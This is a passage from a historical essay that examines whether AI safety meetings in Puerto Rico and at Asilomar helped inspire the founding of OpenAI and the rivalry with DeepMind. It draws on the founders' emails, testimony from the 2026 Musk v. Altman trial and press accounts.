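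In the second essay, Altman proposed regulation. A new government agency would watch for groups that were close to superhuman AI, and companies would regularly show it what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network and get a person's approval before a program improved itself. Groups that complied would receive public money. Altman did not announce a lab, but he wanted rules that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because so much seemed to depend on the first superhuman AI. A reader who agrees and considers himself one of the good guys has a reason to start building.

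Because the essays appeared within about two months after the San Juan meeting, they cannot show what Altman believed before it. They contain two possible signs of the meeting's influence. Altman remarked that people had recently been discussing the dangers of machine intelligence a great deal, and FLI's open letter and Musk's gift were part of that discussion. He also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, the head of MIRI, who had been in San Juan, for reading drafts. This link to the meeting is weak, because Muehlhauser's work at MIRI would have led him to make much the same comments if he had not attended. Altman gave special thanks to another reader, Dario Amodei, who does not appear in the records of the meeting.

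### Sutskever

Sutskever is the founder for whom it is hardest to rule out that the meetings inspired the ambition to build AGI, mainly because so little evidence exists of what he thought about AGI before 2015. He had studied under Hinton in Toronto and worked on AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs far more accurately than earlier ones. He joined Google when it bought the small company that he and Hinton had set up with another student. FLI's list of participants describes him only as a research scientist focusing on neural networks and machine learning. In San Juan, he was among people who treated human-level AI as something to plan for, and eleven months later he left Google for a lab that aimed to build it.

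The accounts of Sutskever's recruitment point to events other than the San Juan meeting. In University of Toronto's *This U of T alum is leading AI research*, Sutskever traced the plan for OpenAI to a dinner with Musk, Altman, Brockman and others at a California restaurant. Altman's version, according to Fortune, starts a little earlier. People kept recommending Sutskever to him as he looked for partners, and he "stalked" Sutskever at a conference. Altman was not in San Juan, so this must have been another conference. AlexNet had made Sutskever sought after, and Altman would presumably have heard of him even if FLI had never invited Sutskever to a meeting.

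The San Juan meeting could still have made Sutskever more likely to say yes, since a stranger's proposal to build human-level AI may seem less absurd after a weekend of hearing Hassabis, Russell and Bostrom discuss it. But he could also have come to take the idea seriously at Google, which had owned DeepMind for a year. Without a message or recollection from Sutskever about the meeting, we can say only that it might have influenced him.

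### Why warnings attracted builders

The broader claim that warnings about AI inspired people to build it has much better support. Metz and colleagues place this paradox at the centre of the whole competition between labs. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct, and it needs four beliefs:

1. Someone can build AGI.
2. Whoever builds it first will have enormous influence over what follows.
3. The people likely to build it first are careless or have bad aims.
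4. I would do it better.

A book or lecture about the dangers of AGI almost necessarily conveys the first two beliefs, because people don't fear a machine they think is impossible or unimportant. The third and fourth depend on what a reader thinks of the rivals and of himself. A reader who holds the first two needs only to think poorly of Google and highly of himself to conclude that he should start a new lab. Bostrom did not recommend that conclusion in *Superintelligence*, where he argued for collaboration between projects and for developing such a machine only for the benefit of everyone.

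The evidence fits this pattern better for some founders than for others. Musk learned of the danger from Hassabis and invested soon afterwards. Altman recommended the book and co-founded a lab within the year. DeepMind fits less well, because Legg was already studying superintelligent machines before Yudkowsky's introduction brought the company Thiel's money. The people who worried about AI therefore gave DeepMind contacts and credibility, and perhaps a sense of mission, more than the original idea. It may also be that people drawn to powerful technology seek out warnings about it, in which case some of these founders would have built labs anyway and given different reasons for doing so.

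These documented cases happened over lunch at SpaceX, in Thiel's living room and through a book, and none took place at an FLI meeting. Critics who conclude from them that FLI's conferences inspired the builders are relying on evidence that supports only the broader claim that warnings did.

### Builders and funders in one room

From the guest list, it looks as though the conference might well have led to a new company, because it brought together people who wanted to build AGI and people who could fund it. The guests included the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious, along with Musk, Tallinn and several other investors. Two of the investors came from Thiel's firm, Founders Fund: Nosek, who had launched it, and Aaron VanDevender, its chief scientist.

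However, most of these people already knew each other. Founders Fund had backed both DeepMind and SpaceX, and had organised the conference where Musk met Hassabis. Scott Phoenix of Vicarious had once been entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund. Nosek had joined Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind, and Tallinn, like Musk, had invested in the company. FLI introduced this existing circle of builders and funders to academics. New connections would mostly have been between the circle and outsiders such as Sutskever or Christiano. Those connections could have had an unrecorded effect on OpenAI's founding, more by introducing people to each other than by changing what they believed about AGI.

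Press coverage reached far more people than the meeting did. Since no reporters attended, the coverage came from the open letter, Musk's gift and the famous names attached to both. By December, FLI was complaining of "media fear mongering" about AI. Such coverage can still attract people to building AGI, for the reasons above, but FLI was adding to coverage that Musk's warnings and Bostrom's book had started in 2014.

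The Asilomar meeting, two years later, could have done little to spread the ambition among these six, because each was already leading or working at a lab that aimed at AGI. It could have had more effect on the younger researchers in the audience and on people who watched from home. Sam Harris, who sat on the superintelligence panel with Musk and Hassabis, put the discussion on his website that month as *Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?* (2017). Six years later, a commenter on an online repost of Altman's essays recalled that Hassabis, Bostrom and others on the panel had proposed a period of rapid development. The commenter guessed that the purpose was to provoke regulation while less was at stake. If viewers took that lesson from the panel, the meeting gave them a safety argument for moving fast, but one viewer's reading is only slight evidence that many did.

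### Respectability

The best argument that San Juan mattered is about hiring. According to Altman, the problem in 2014 was that researchers were afraid to be seen talking about AGI. A lab needs dozens of researchers, and most of them have reputations to protect. If the meeting made AGI a subject that serious scientists could discuss, it made labs easier to staff, even if it gave no founder a new idea.

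The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose its guests well for that purpose. The organising committee it listed included Russell and Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Horvitz and Selman, who chaired an earlier expert panel on the long-term future of AI. Francesca Rossi, also on the committee, was president of the International Joint Conference on AI, and Thomas Dietterich, a guest, was president of the main American AI society. When people of that standing spend a morning on "Creating human-level AI: how and when?", a young researcher can ask the same question with little risk to their career.

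Participants remember a change in attitudes to safety rather than in ambition to build AGI. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark says FLI wanted to move the conversation from worrying about AI to working on its risks, and he credits the meeting with bringing safety research into the mainstream. FLI's review of 2015 says that few AI researchers were worried at the start of the year and that most were open to safety work by the end. Both accounts come from the organisers, who had an interest in seeing their conference as a success. They also don't establish the critics' claim that the meetings spread the ambition to build AGI, since a researcher can support safety work while regarding AGI as a fantasy.

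In December 2015, eleven months after the San Juan meeting and while OpenAI was hiring, leading figures in AI could still dismiss AGI in public. At the symposium where Legg spoke that month, LeCun said he didn't want to talk about human-level intelligence because he didn't know what it meant. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about it to worrying about how hard it would be to travel to Alpha Centauri, though he was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI. Both thought progress in the field might soon stall for years. A month earlier, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) had reported that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction from nearer problems. It quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex".

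Researchers took AGI more seriously than they had in 2010, but the meeting was only one possible cause. Google had paid $650 million for a company whose stated purpose was AGI, and $44 million for a company formed by Hinton, Sutskever and another of Hinton's students. AI systems also kept improving. A researcher who wondered in late 2015 whether an AGI lab was a sensible place to work could consider those acquisitions as well as the signatures on FLI's letter. The letter probably helped with some hires, particularly among people who cared about safety and wanted to know that senior researchers did too. To find out how many, one would have to ask the researchers who joined OpenAI in its first year. Their reasons for joining would be better evidence of whether the meeting spread the ambition to build AGI than anything OpenAI's founders have said.

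## How OpenAI was founded as a counterweight to DeepMind

According to the second and third premises of the charge, the meetings created or sharpened distrust among people who went on to run labs, which led to OpenAI. OpenAI's founders planned the lab by email in 2015, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made many of those emails public. But lawyers and OpenAI chose most of the published emails to win a dispute over who had promised what, and the founders also made plans by phone and over dinner.

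### Altman's proposal

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". He believed he could hire many of the top fifty researchers and pay them like the staff of a successful start-up, while the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

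Altman assumed that AGI would arrive whatever he did, so he asked only who should build it. But a new lab could also affect how soon AGI arrived and how many teams were competing when it did. In the 2013 race model, an extra team can raise the danger even if its intentions are good. Altman also did not ask how Google might react to a rival that hired away its researchers.

A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent Musk a plan in five parts. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), the mission was to "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious how to do that, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates,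 the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers' pay would not depend on what they built, which Altman hoped would remove some conflicts of interest. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all."

The last part of the plan concerned a letter calling for regulation, which the two men had evidently discussed before. In his essays a few months earlier, Altman had put regulation at the centre of his proposals. He now wanted to wait until the lab was going and then release the letter as someone who was building AI himself, according to the text in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. He also offered to leave Musk's name off the letter.

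### The quarrel with Page

Musk gives a different account of OpenAI's origin. He told the court in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk placed this conversation in 2015. Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied this would be fine as long as AI survived (quoted in Aaj English, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*).

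Other accounts disagree about the date of the quarrel. Metz and colleagues, in the New York Times, place it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, while Isaacson, Musk's biographer, places it in 2013. In the Times account, guests gathered to listen as Page described a future in which many kinds of intelligence compete and the best one wins.

If the Times is right, the insult cannot have given anyone the idea for OpenAI, because Altman had sent his first email more than a month before July and Musk had already agreed to the plan. The quarrel could still have made Musk more determined, since he did not settle the money or his role until the autumn. If Isaacson is right, the quarrel may help explain why Musk tried to buy DeepMind late that year. But Musk then waited well over a year before backing a new lab, and did so only after Altman wrote to him. Both dates may be right. Musk has said he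 used to stay at Page's house and talk about AI safety late into the night, so the two men probably had the same argument more than once.

In a September 2025 deposition, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk repeated that recruiting Sutskever had ended his friendship with Page. If so, the two were still friends in December 2015, so the insult seems less decisive than it sounded in court.

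There is little reason to connect Musk and Page's quarrel with the San Juan meeting, whichever date is right. A quarrel in 2013 would have come before the meeting. If they quarreled in July 2015, the meeting had taken place six months earlier without Page on its guest list, and they were arguing about whether human survival matters, which they could have disagreed about without a conference.

### The Rosewood dinner and Sutskever's recruitment

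That summer Altman and Musk had dinner with Brockman, Sutskever and others at the Rosewood, a hotel in Menlo Park, California. Sutskever later traced the plan for OpenAI to this dinner, though Altman and Musk had probably agreed on an outline by then. Brockman testified about a dinner on AI with the two men, probably the same one, and the first thing he remembered Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?", according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a repost of a Verge report. Musk was suing Brockman when Brockman testified, so Brockman had a reason to make him look obsessive, and he was recalling a conversation from more than ten years before. Still, the question fits what Musk wrote about DeepMind in the November after the dinner.

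Sutskever was the most important recruit, and Google tried hard to keep him. He turned down an offer of $6 million a year, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. In his deposition, Musk said that Sutskever changed his mind several times while Page, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and Hassabis did everything they could to keep him.

Musk told the jury that he had played a central part in persuading Sutskever to join. But Brockman said, according to Local News Matters, that he had talked to Sutskever repeatedly while Sutskever wavered, and finally got a yes by text message just before the launch. The emails support Brockman's account of the last step. On the morning of the launch, Musk had to ask Altman whether Sutskever had "come back with a solid yes". Altman confirmed it little more than an hour before the announcement. Musk may have done more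 at an earlier stage, and his name and money must have made the offer easier to accept.

Musk and Sutskever were both in San Juan in January, and they may have met there. If they did, Musk would have known one of the field's best researchers before anybody proposed a lab. But neither man is known to have said they met there, and Altman was looking for Sutskever because other people had recommended him.

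### The name and the billion dollars

By October, Altman was planning to start with $100 million. He hoped Gates would contribute but expected nothing from Mark Zuckerberg, who had his own AI laboratory at Facebook. He also proposed a safety board, initially just himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that turned out to be heading in the wrong direction.

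On 20 November, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk objected to other parts of the design. He wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator, and he thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better than a nonprofit alone.

Later that month, Musk came to support an independent nonprofit and suggested calling it "Freemind". He said the name conveyed intelligence freely available to all, "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In Tolkien's novels, the one ring gives its owner power over everyone else's rings. Musk added that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he should act on that belief, even if doing so hurt SpaceX and Tesla somewhat. According to Internal Tech Emails (2026), Brockman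 suggested Axon, AI Summer and Difference Engine, none of which alludes to a rival.

Brockman also described the purpose differently. On 22 November, he sent Musk a draft of the announcement and wrote that he hoped to enter the field as "a neutral group", work with many others, and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company winning. Musk liked the draft but not the funding figure in it. He replied that they needed a number much bigger than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not.

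OpenAI never received anything like that from donors. Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports Brockman's testimony that the nonprofit's donors had given less than $150 million altogether. A 2016 tax return on The Verge's list shows 52 employees and about $13 million in revenue. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, later put DeepMind's operating expenses for the same year at about $250 million, not counting computers.

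OpenAI therefore looked much larger in December 2015 than it was. This could have accelerated the race, because competitors react to what they believe about a rival. If DeepMind's managers took the billion-dollar pledge at face value, they might have hurried even though OpenAI was not yet a threat to them.

### Launch day

Musk told Altman on 8 December that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top researchers. On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman wrote that he had "just got word" that DeepMind planned to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to kill the lab. He said DeepMind's people were cornering recruits at NIPS, the field's main annual conference. He asked Musk if he would mind raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

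Altman was repeating what somebody had told him, and it may have been exaggerated, but the rumour had an effect. In February 2016, Brockman wrote that the founding team's salaries had started at $175,000 and gone up by $100,000 the day after the launch. In return, he had asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

Labs were already bidding for researchers before OpenAI existed. In the same email, Brockman wrote that one of his colleagues had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory. OpenAI joined this competition and probably raised researchers' pay a little. Higher pay may attract people to the field and speed it up, but it doesn't by itself make any lab less careful.

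The founders' remarks about DeepMind that day are more worrying. Musk wrote to the team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side. Altman reported that recruits were joking that DeepMind's offers unfortunately lacked "do the right thing" in their favour. These remarks suggest that OpenAI began with a good deal of enmity, in the sense used in the 2013 model.

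Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at DeepMind, called most of the emails' claims about the company "absolute rubbish" when the emails became public, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024). He said that DeepMind had opened its labs to these people, "especially Elon", and that they had abused its openness. De Freitas was defending his old employer, but his complaint suggests that the distrust eventually became mutual. Hassabis was still cordial when he wrote to Musk on 2 January 2016 to object to OpenAI's plans for open publication. He began with New Year wishes to Musk's family and congratulations on a rocket landing, as Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows.

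### Rivalry inside the lab

On 19 February 2016, two months after the launch, Musk pressed his colleagues to hurry. In an email that OpenAI has published, he wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" was growing every year and would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that talented people everywhere would take notice. Sutskever, the scientist in the exchange who knew most about the subject, was calmer. He answered that nobody could build human-level AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He expected a respectable result by Musk's deadline, but thought that anything that changed the field would take longer.

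Two days later Brockman asked how much to offer new recruits, and Musk told him to offer more. Musk wrote that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if a company with a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. Musk's description exaggerates Hassabis's version of the single-project view.

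Competition soon made Musk doubt the nonprofit as well. In December 2016, he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that setting up OpenAI as a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because "sense of urgency is not as high". In July 2017, Sutskever set out what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI: the best AI results every year, an increase from 600 to 5,000 specialised chips as soon as possible, and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He was comparing OpenAI with Google. A lab with no rival might also have wanted more computers, but it would have had less reason to seek an advantage.

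In late summer 2017, the founders negotiated over a for-profit company that could raise the money, and Musk wanted control of it. Brockman and Sutskever objected in a 20 September email titled "Honest Thoughts", which ABC News covered in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough.

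This is the clearest statement by any founder other than Musk that fear of Hassabis was part of OpenAI's purpose. Brockman and Sutskever were writing nearly two years after the founding, and they had a tactical reason to mention Hassabis, since they wanted to use Musk's fear of him to argue against Musk's demand. But they did not have to say that they shared the concern.

The email also weakens the idea that OpenAI's founders distrusted Hassabis because of something he had said or done. By 2017, Brockman and Sutskever feared a dictatorship under their own co-founder, and in the same email they told Altman they could not fully trust his judgement. People who believe AGI will give its owner enormous power have a reason to distrust anyone who might own it, whether a rival they have never met or a colleague of two years.

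Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That month Shivon Zilis, an adviser to both Musk and OpenAI, wrote to him that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could do this. In November he told a friend he had lost confidence that OpenAI could be "an effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind" and would try to build one at Tesla instead.

### The 2026 trial

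The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found on 18 May that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, OPB reported. Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint, so the verdict is not evidence of why the founders started OpenAI. Musk said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

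All four founders testified, and each stood to gain from a particular version of events. Musk needed the jury to believe that he had funded a charity which the others then stole. He testified that after his talks with Page, he asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and arrived at "an open-source nonprofit", an answer that suited his case. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned him about his emails from before the founding on whether a standard company would be better. Musk also acknowledged that his newer lab, xAI, is for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

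Altman needed the jury to see Musk as a man who had lost a power struggle. He testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also said Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk's lawyers used testimony from former colleagues to attack Altman's honesty, but the emails support his account of the co-founders' view, since Brockman and Sutskever had objected to one-man control in 2017.

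Brockman, who held a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion, told the jury that Musk had talked about Hassabis "many, many times" in the early years and had been "fixated" on him. He also testified that OpenAI's nonprofit mission had given it "moral high ground" over competitors such as DeepMind. Musk's lawyer responded with an August 2017 entry from Brockman's private journal, which asked, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" The founders were discussing a for-profit company at the time, so the entry is weak evidence of his motives in 2015.

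Sutskever had a stake of about $7 billion in OpenAI. He was the witness best placed to say whether the San Juan meeting had affected its founding, because he had attended the meeting and, unlike Musk, was not a party to the lawsuit. But the lawyers were more interested in Altman's conduct and his brief removal in 2023. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever said this conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

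Musk and Brockman were on opposite sides and disagreed about a great deal, but both said OpenAI's founders meant the lab as an answer to Google. Their agreement is some evidence that this is true, but it would be stronger evidence if the story did not flatter them both, since people would rather say they founded a lab to protect humanity from a monopoly than to get rich or famous.

### Competing explanations

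The quarrel with Page is the least likely main cause, although Musk swore that it was. Its date is uncertain, and if the later date is correct, the quarrel happened after the plan was made. In the published 2015 emails with Altman and Brockman about the new lab, Musk focused on DeepMind and Google as companies and didn't mention Page's insult.

Musk's failed attempt to buy DeepMind in 2013 explains more, including why he feared that company in particular and why he said yes to Altman so readily. It also fits his demand for control in 2017, since he had already tried to own a lab that might build AGI. Musk had an obvious reason not to tell a jury that he had founded a charity after failing to buy a company. But the failed bid doesn't explain why he acted in 2015, more than a year later, or why Altman, who had no part in it, wanted a lab.

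Altman's ambition explains the timing best. He wrote first, drafted the plan, gave himself a seat among the five people who would decide how to use AGI, and looked for researchers. Even the remark about Google in his first email may have been partly a sales pitch. Musk was rich, was known to fear AI, and had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, so a proposal to beat Google was likely to appeal to him. An undated note, which PC Gamer attributes to Altman and places in about 2016 to 2018, refers to "race dynamics" with Hassabis and adds "gotta get there first". The note also includes the remark that being "the Kings of AI is not so bad".

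Altman could hardly have launched the same lab by himself. In June he told Musk that Musk's public support alone would help with recruiting. Without Musk, Altman would probably have started a smaller project inside Y Combinator, perhaps with $100 million in pledges and perhaps without Sutskever.

The fear of monopoly appears in more of the documents than any other motive, from Altman's first email to "Freemind" and "Honest Thoughts". In April 2016, long before anyone sued, Musk wrote that it was wise to ensure no one company or person controlled AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) similarly describes Altman and Musk as wanting to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis did.

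However, "counterweight" can mean a lab that balances DeepMind or one that tries to beat it. In March 2016, Brockman told a fact checker that many AI agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. On this theory, OpenAI should make sure that nobody gets far ahead, itself included, which is the opposite of the single-project view. But Altman's plan of June 2015 was to create the *first* general AI. Unlike a lab that only wants balance, a lab that wants to be first has to keep hurrying after it has caught up, and so do its rivals. The founders don't seem to have chosen between the two aims, and by 2017 Sutskever was asking for an overwhelming advantage.

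These explanations are compatible. Most likely, Altman had the idea, Musk agreed because he already feared Google's ownership of DeepMind, and a shared dislike of monopoly let both men, and later Brockman and Sutskever, see a new lab as a public service. The third premise is therefore largely true, since distrust of DeepMind and Google did help produce OpenAI. The second premise is more doubtful, because Musk's distrust was at least a year old when he arrived in San Juan.

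### Where Puerto Rico appears

None of the founders mentions the San Juan meeting in the published emails of 2015. Altman explains from scratch why he wants a lab, without referring to FLI or to anything Musk might have heard in January. In court, Musk credited Page with prompting the founding of OpenAI.

This absence is evidence against the charge, but it isn't conclusive. The lawyers were looking for promises about money and control, so they had no reason to enter an email about a conference into evidence. The founding emails also begin in late May, so they don't cover the first four months after the meeting. A message from Musk in February 2015 about what he had heard from Hassabis could still turn up.

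One later email is more consistent with the critics' view. In 2016, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding had been "extremely alarming", according to Digitpatrox. If that dinner took place during the San Juan weekend, the meeting gave Musk at least one new reason to fear DeepMind. But he and Hassabis had known each other since about 2012 and had other occasions to meet, including a session of DeepMind's safety board in August 2015, so the dinner could have taken place at another time.

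In a December 2018 exchange in The Verge's list of exhibits, Musk told Altman that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%." Altman asked to talk about how to raise it, and the two agreed to meet in Puerto Rico later that week. FLI held another conference there in the first days of January 2019, which may be why they were both going. By then OpenAI was three years old and Musk had left its board.

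FLI also appears in the exhibits, in a July 2018 update from Zilis about a letter on autonomous weapons that the institute planned to publish. Stuart Russell, one of the San Juan organisers, testified at the trial as an expert witness for Musk. He told the jury that until somebody solves the problem of making AI safe, "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". On cross-examination he agreed that if Tesla was trying to build AGI, the same incentives would apply to Musk.

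## What rivals learned and arranged at safety meetings

A meeting about AI safety can speed up the race to build AGI even if nobody changes their mind about AGI. When people who build AI discuss its dangers, they almost inevitably reveal something about their progress and plans. They also meet investors and competitors over meals, where they can make private deals. Critics of the Puerto Rico and Asilomar meetings rarely spell this out. The clearest case of a rival learning too much comes from DeepMind's own safety board, which FLI did not organise, while the clearest case of private dealing comes from Asilomar.

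### DeepMind's safety board

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they insisted on a board to oversee its AGI technology. The board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. According to Metz and colleagues, Google sent Page, Brin and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. Musk also attended, along with Reid Hoffman, an investor who had worked with him at PayPal, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival.

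The founders said that they were pushing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned of an explosion in disinformation and expected AI to replace so many jobs that the public would accuse Google of stealing people's livelihoods. He wanted Google to share its wealth through a universal basic income, a regular payment to people who could no longer find work. Musk agreed. Schmidt called the worries completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it took away.

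The board never met again. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that Musk dismissed the board as nonsense, though in cruder language.

The board's membership largely explains the failure. The founders had asked for independent technologists and ethicists, but three of those present ran the company the board was meant to watch. Google already owned DeepMind, so the outsiders had little power to force it to do anything. Google's leaders also disagreed with Suleyman about whether there was much to worry about. Musk, who had tried to buy DeepMind less than two years earlier, had by then agreed to help Altman start a competitor. Within four months both he and Hoffman had pledged money to OpenAI, after which DeepMind could hardly have briefed them on its plans again.

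### What Musk could have learned

In *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind told through Hassabis's life, Sebastian Mallaby accuses Musk and Hoffman of double-crossing Hassabis. By his account, DeepMind invited the two men in good faith, and they used what they heard of its plans to found OpenAI.

Musk had accepted Altman's plan for a lab by email on 24 June, seven weeks before the board met, so the strongest version of this claim, that he got the idea at the meeting, is wrong. Mallaby does not seem to believe it either. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, he said that Musk needed a new plan in 2015 because he had failed to buy DeepMind, and that Altman suggested a rival lab to him. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. That makes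 him a very good source on how betrayed Hassabis felt, but a weaker one on what Musk did with the information.

Metz and colleagues date the board's only meeting to August, which is more credible than Isaacson's earlier timing. They give an exact date and relied on three people familiar with the event, while Isaacson gives no date. He puts the meeting before Musk's private talk with President Obama in May 2015, and therefore probably before Altman's first email about a lab. In his version, Musk left the meeting disillusioned and began hosting dinners about how to counter Google. That order of events would make the accusation stronger, so a calendar or email showing that the board met in the spring would reopen the question of where OpenAI came from.

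A meeting in August could still have hastened OpenAI's founding or changed how it was set up. In June Musk had agreed only to an outline, and the founders did not settle the funding, the structure or Sutskever's recruitment until November and December. Watching Google's leaders dismiss Suleyman's warnings may have convinced Musk that nobody would restrain DeepMind from within. However, he already knew what Page thought about AI, since the two had argued about it for years.

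Evidence that Musk used technical secrets is harder to find. In his emails of February 2016, he attributed DeepMind's prospects to its resources and talent, which anyone competing for the same researchers would have known about. He also seems to have been guessing, since he advised in one of these emails that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

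DeepMind revealed much more in public than at safety meetings. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of Go, a board game far more complex than chess, while 200 million people watched online. Mallaby says DeepMind offered a $1 million prize and brought in all the media it could find. By the time of the match, according to Metz and colleagues, Musk was rethinking how OpenAI should be run and badly wanted it to produce something that would close the gap with Google. If news of a rival's progress made OpenAI hurry, the match is a more likely cause than a conversation about basic income.

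The board meeting at SpaceX was riskier for DeepMind than the San Juan meeting, because a board that is supposed to oversee a company has a much better claim to hear its real plans. Hassabis did speak at San Juan on how and when people might build human-level AI, and Musk and Sutskever were among the guests. But the guests also included several investors and the founders of Vicarious, who were already competing with him, so he had good reason to say no more than he would at an academic conference.

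### Private talks at Asilomar

By January 2017 DeepMind's founders wanted to free the company from Google's control. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He sold it to Google in 2014 because the largest technology companies were spending so much on researchers that he saw no other choice. The safety board, which had met once, was supposed to make up for the lost independence.

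At Asilomar, Hassabis and Suleyman got Hoffman to promise $1 billion for a DeepMind independent of Google. They also pressed Page and Kent Walker, Google's general counsel, to let them spin DeepMind out. Leaders of OpenAI attended the same conference, which The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) describes as a private gathering of the field's leading figures.

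Hoffman's promise of a billion dollars was several times larger than everything OpenAI's nonprofit ever received from donors, but it was still not much for a lab of DeepMind's size. It would have lasted about four years at DeepMind's reported spending for 2016, which left out computers. Mallaby says that Google came to put nearly a billion dollars a year into DeepMind's research, and at that rate the money would have lasted little more than one year. DeepMind would also have needed computing power. Mallaby told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis had turned down Musk's bid for DeepMind because Musk had no serious computing power, and Hoffman's money would not have provided any either until someone spent it on computers.

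The attempt to leave failed. Metz and colleagues report that Google responded in 2017 by raising the pay and stock awards of DeepMind's founders and staff, who stayed. Hoffman's money may have improved their bargaining position by making their threat to leave more believable. But they gained no independence that year, and the safety board did not come back.

The founders' motives look more like concern about safety than rivalry with OpenAI. They were increasingly worried about what Google would do with their inventions, and they had asked for outside control of AGI in 2014, before OpenAI existed. But safety was not their only motive, since independence would also have given them more power, and higher pay was apparently enough to keep them. Hoffman's motives are less clear. He had backed OpenAI thirteen months earlier and was now offering money to the lab that OpenAI's founders had set out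 to counterbalance. He may have thought the world would be safer with two labs outside the control of large companies, or wanted a share in whichever one succeeded.

If DeepMind had become independent, the race might have become more crowded. Google would presumably have kept its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, so one company with two laboratories would have become two competitors, each with its own investors. But an independent DeepMind might also have felt less pressure to turn its research into products, and so have been more careful.

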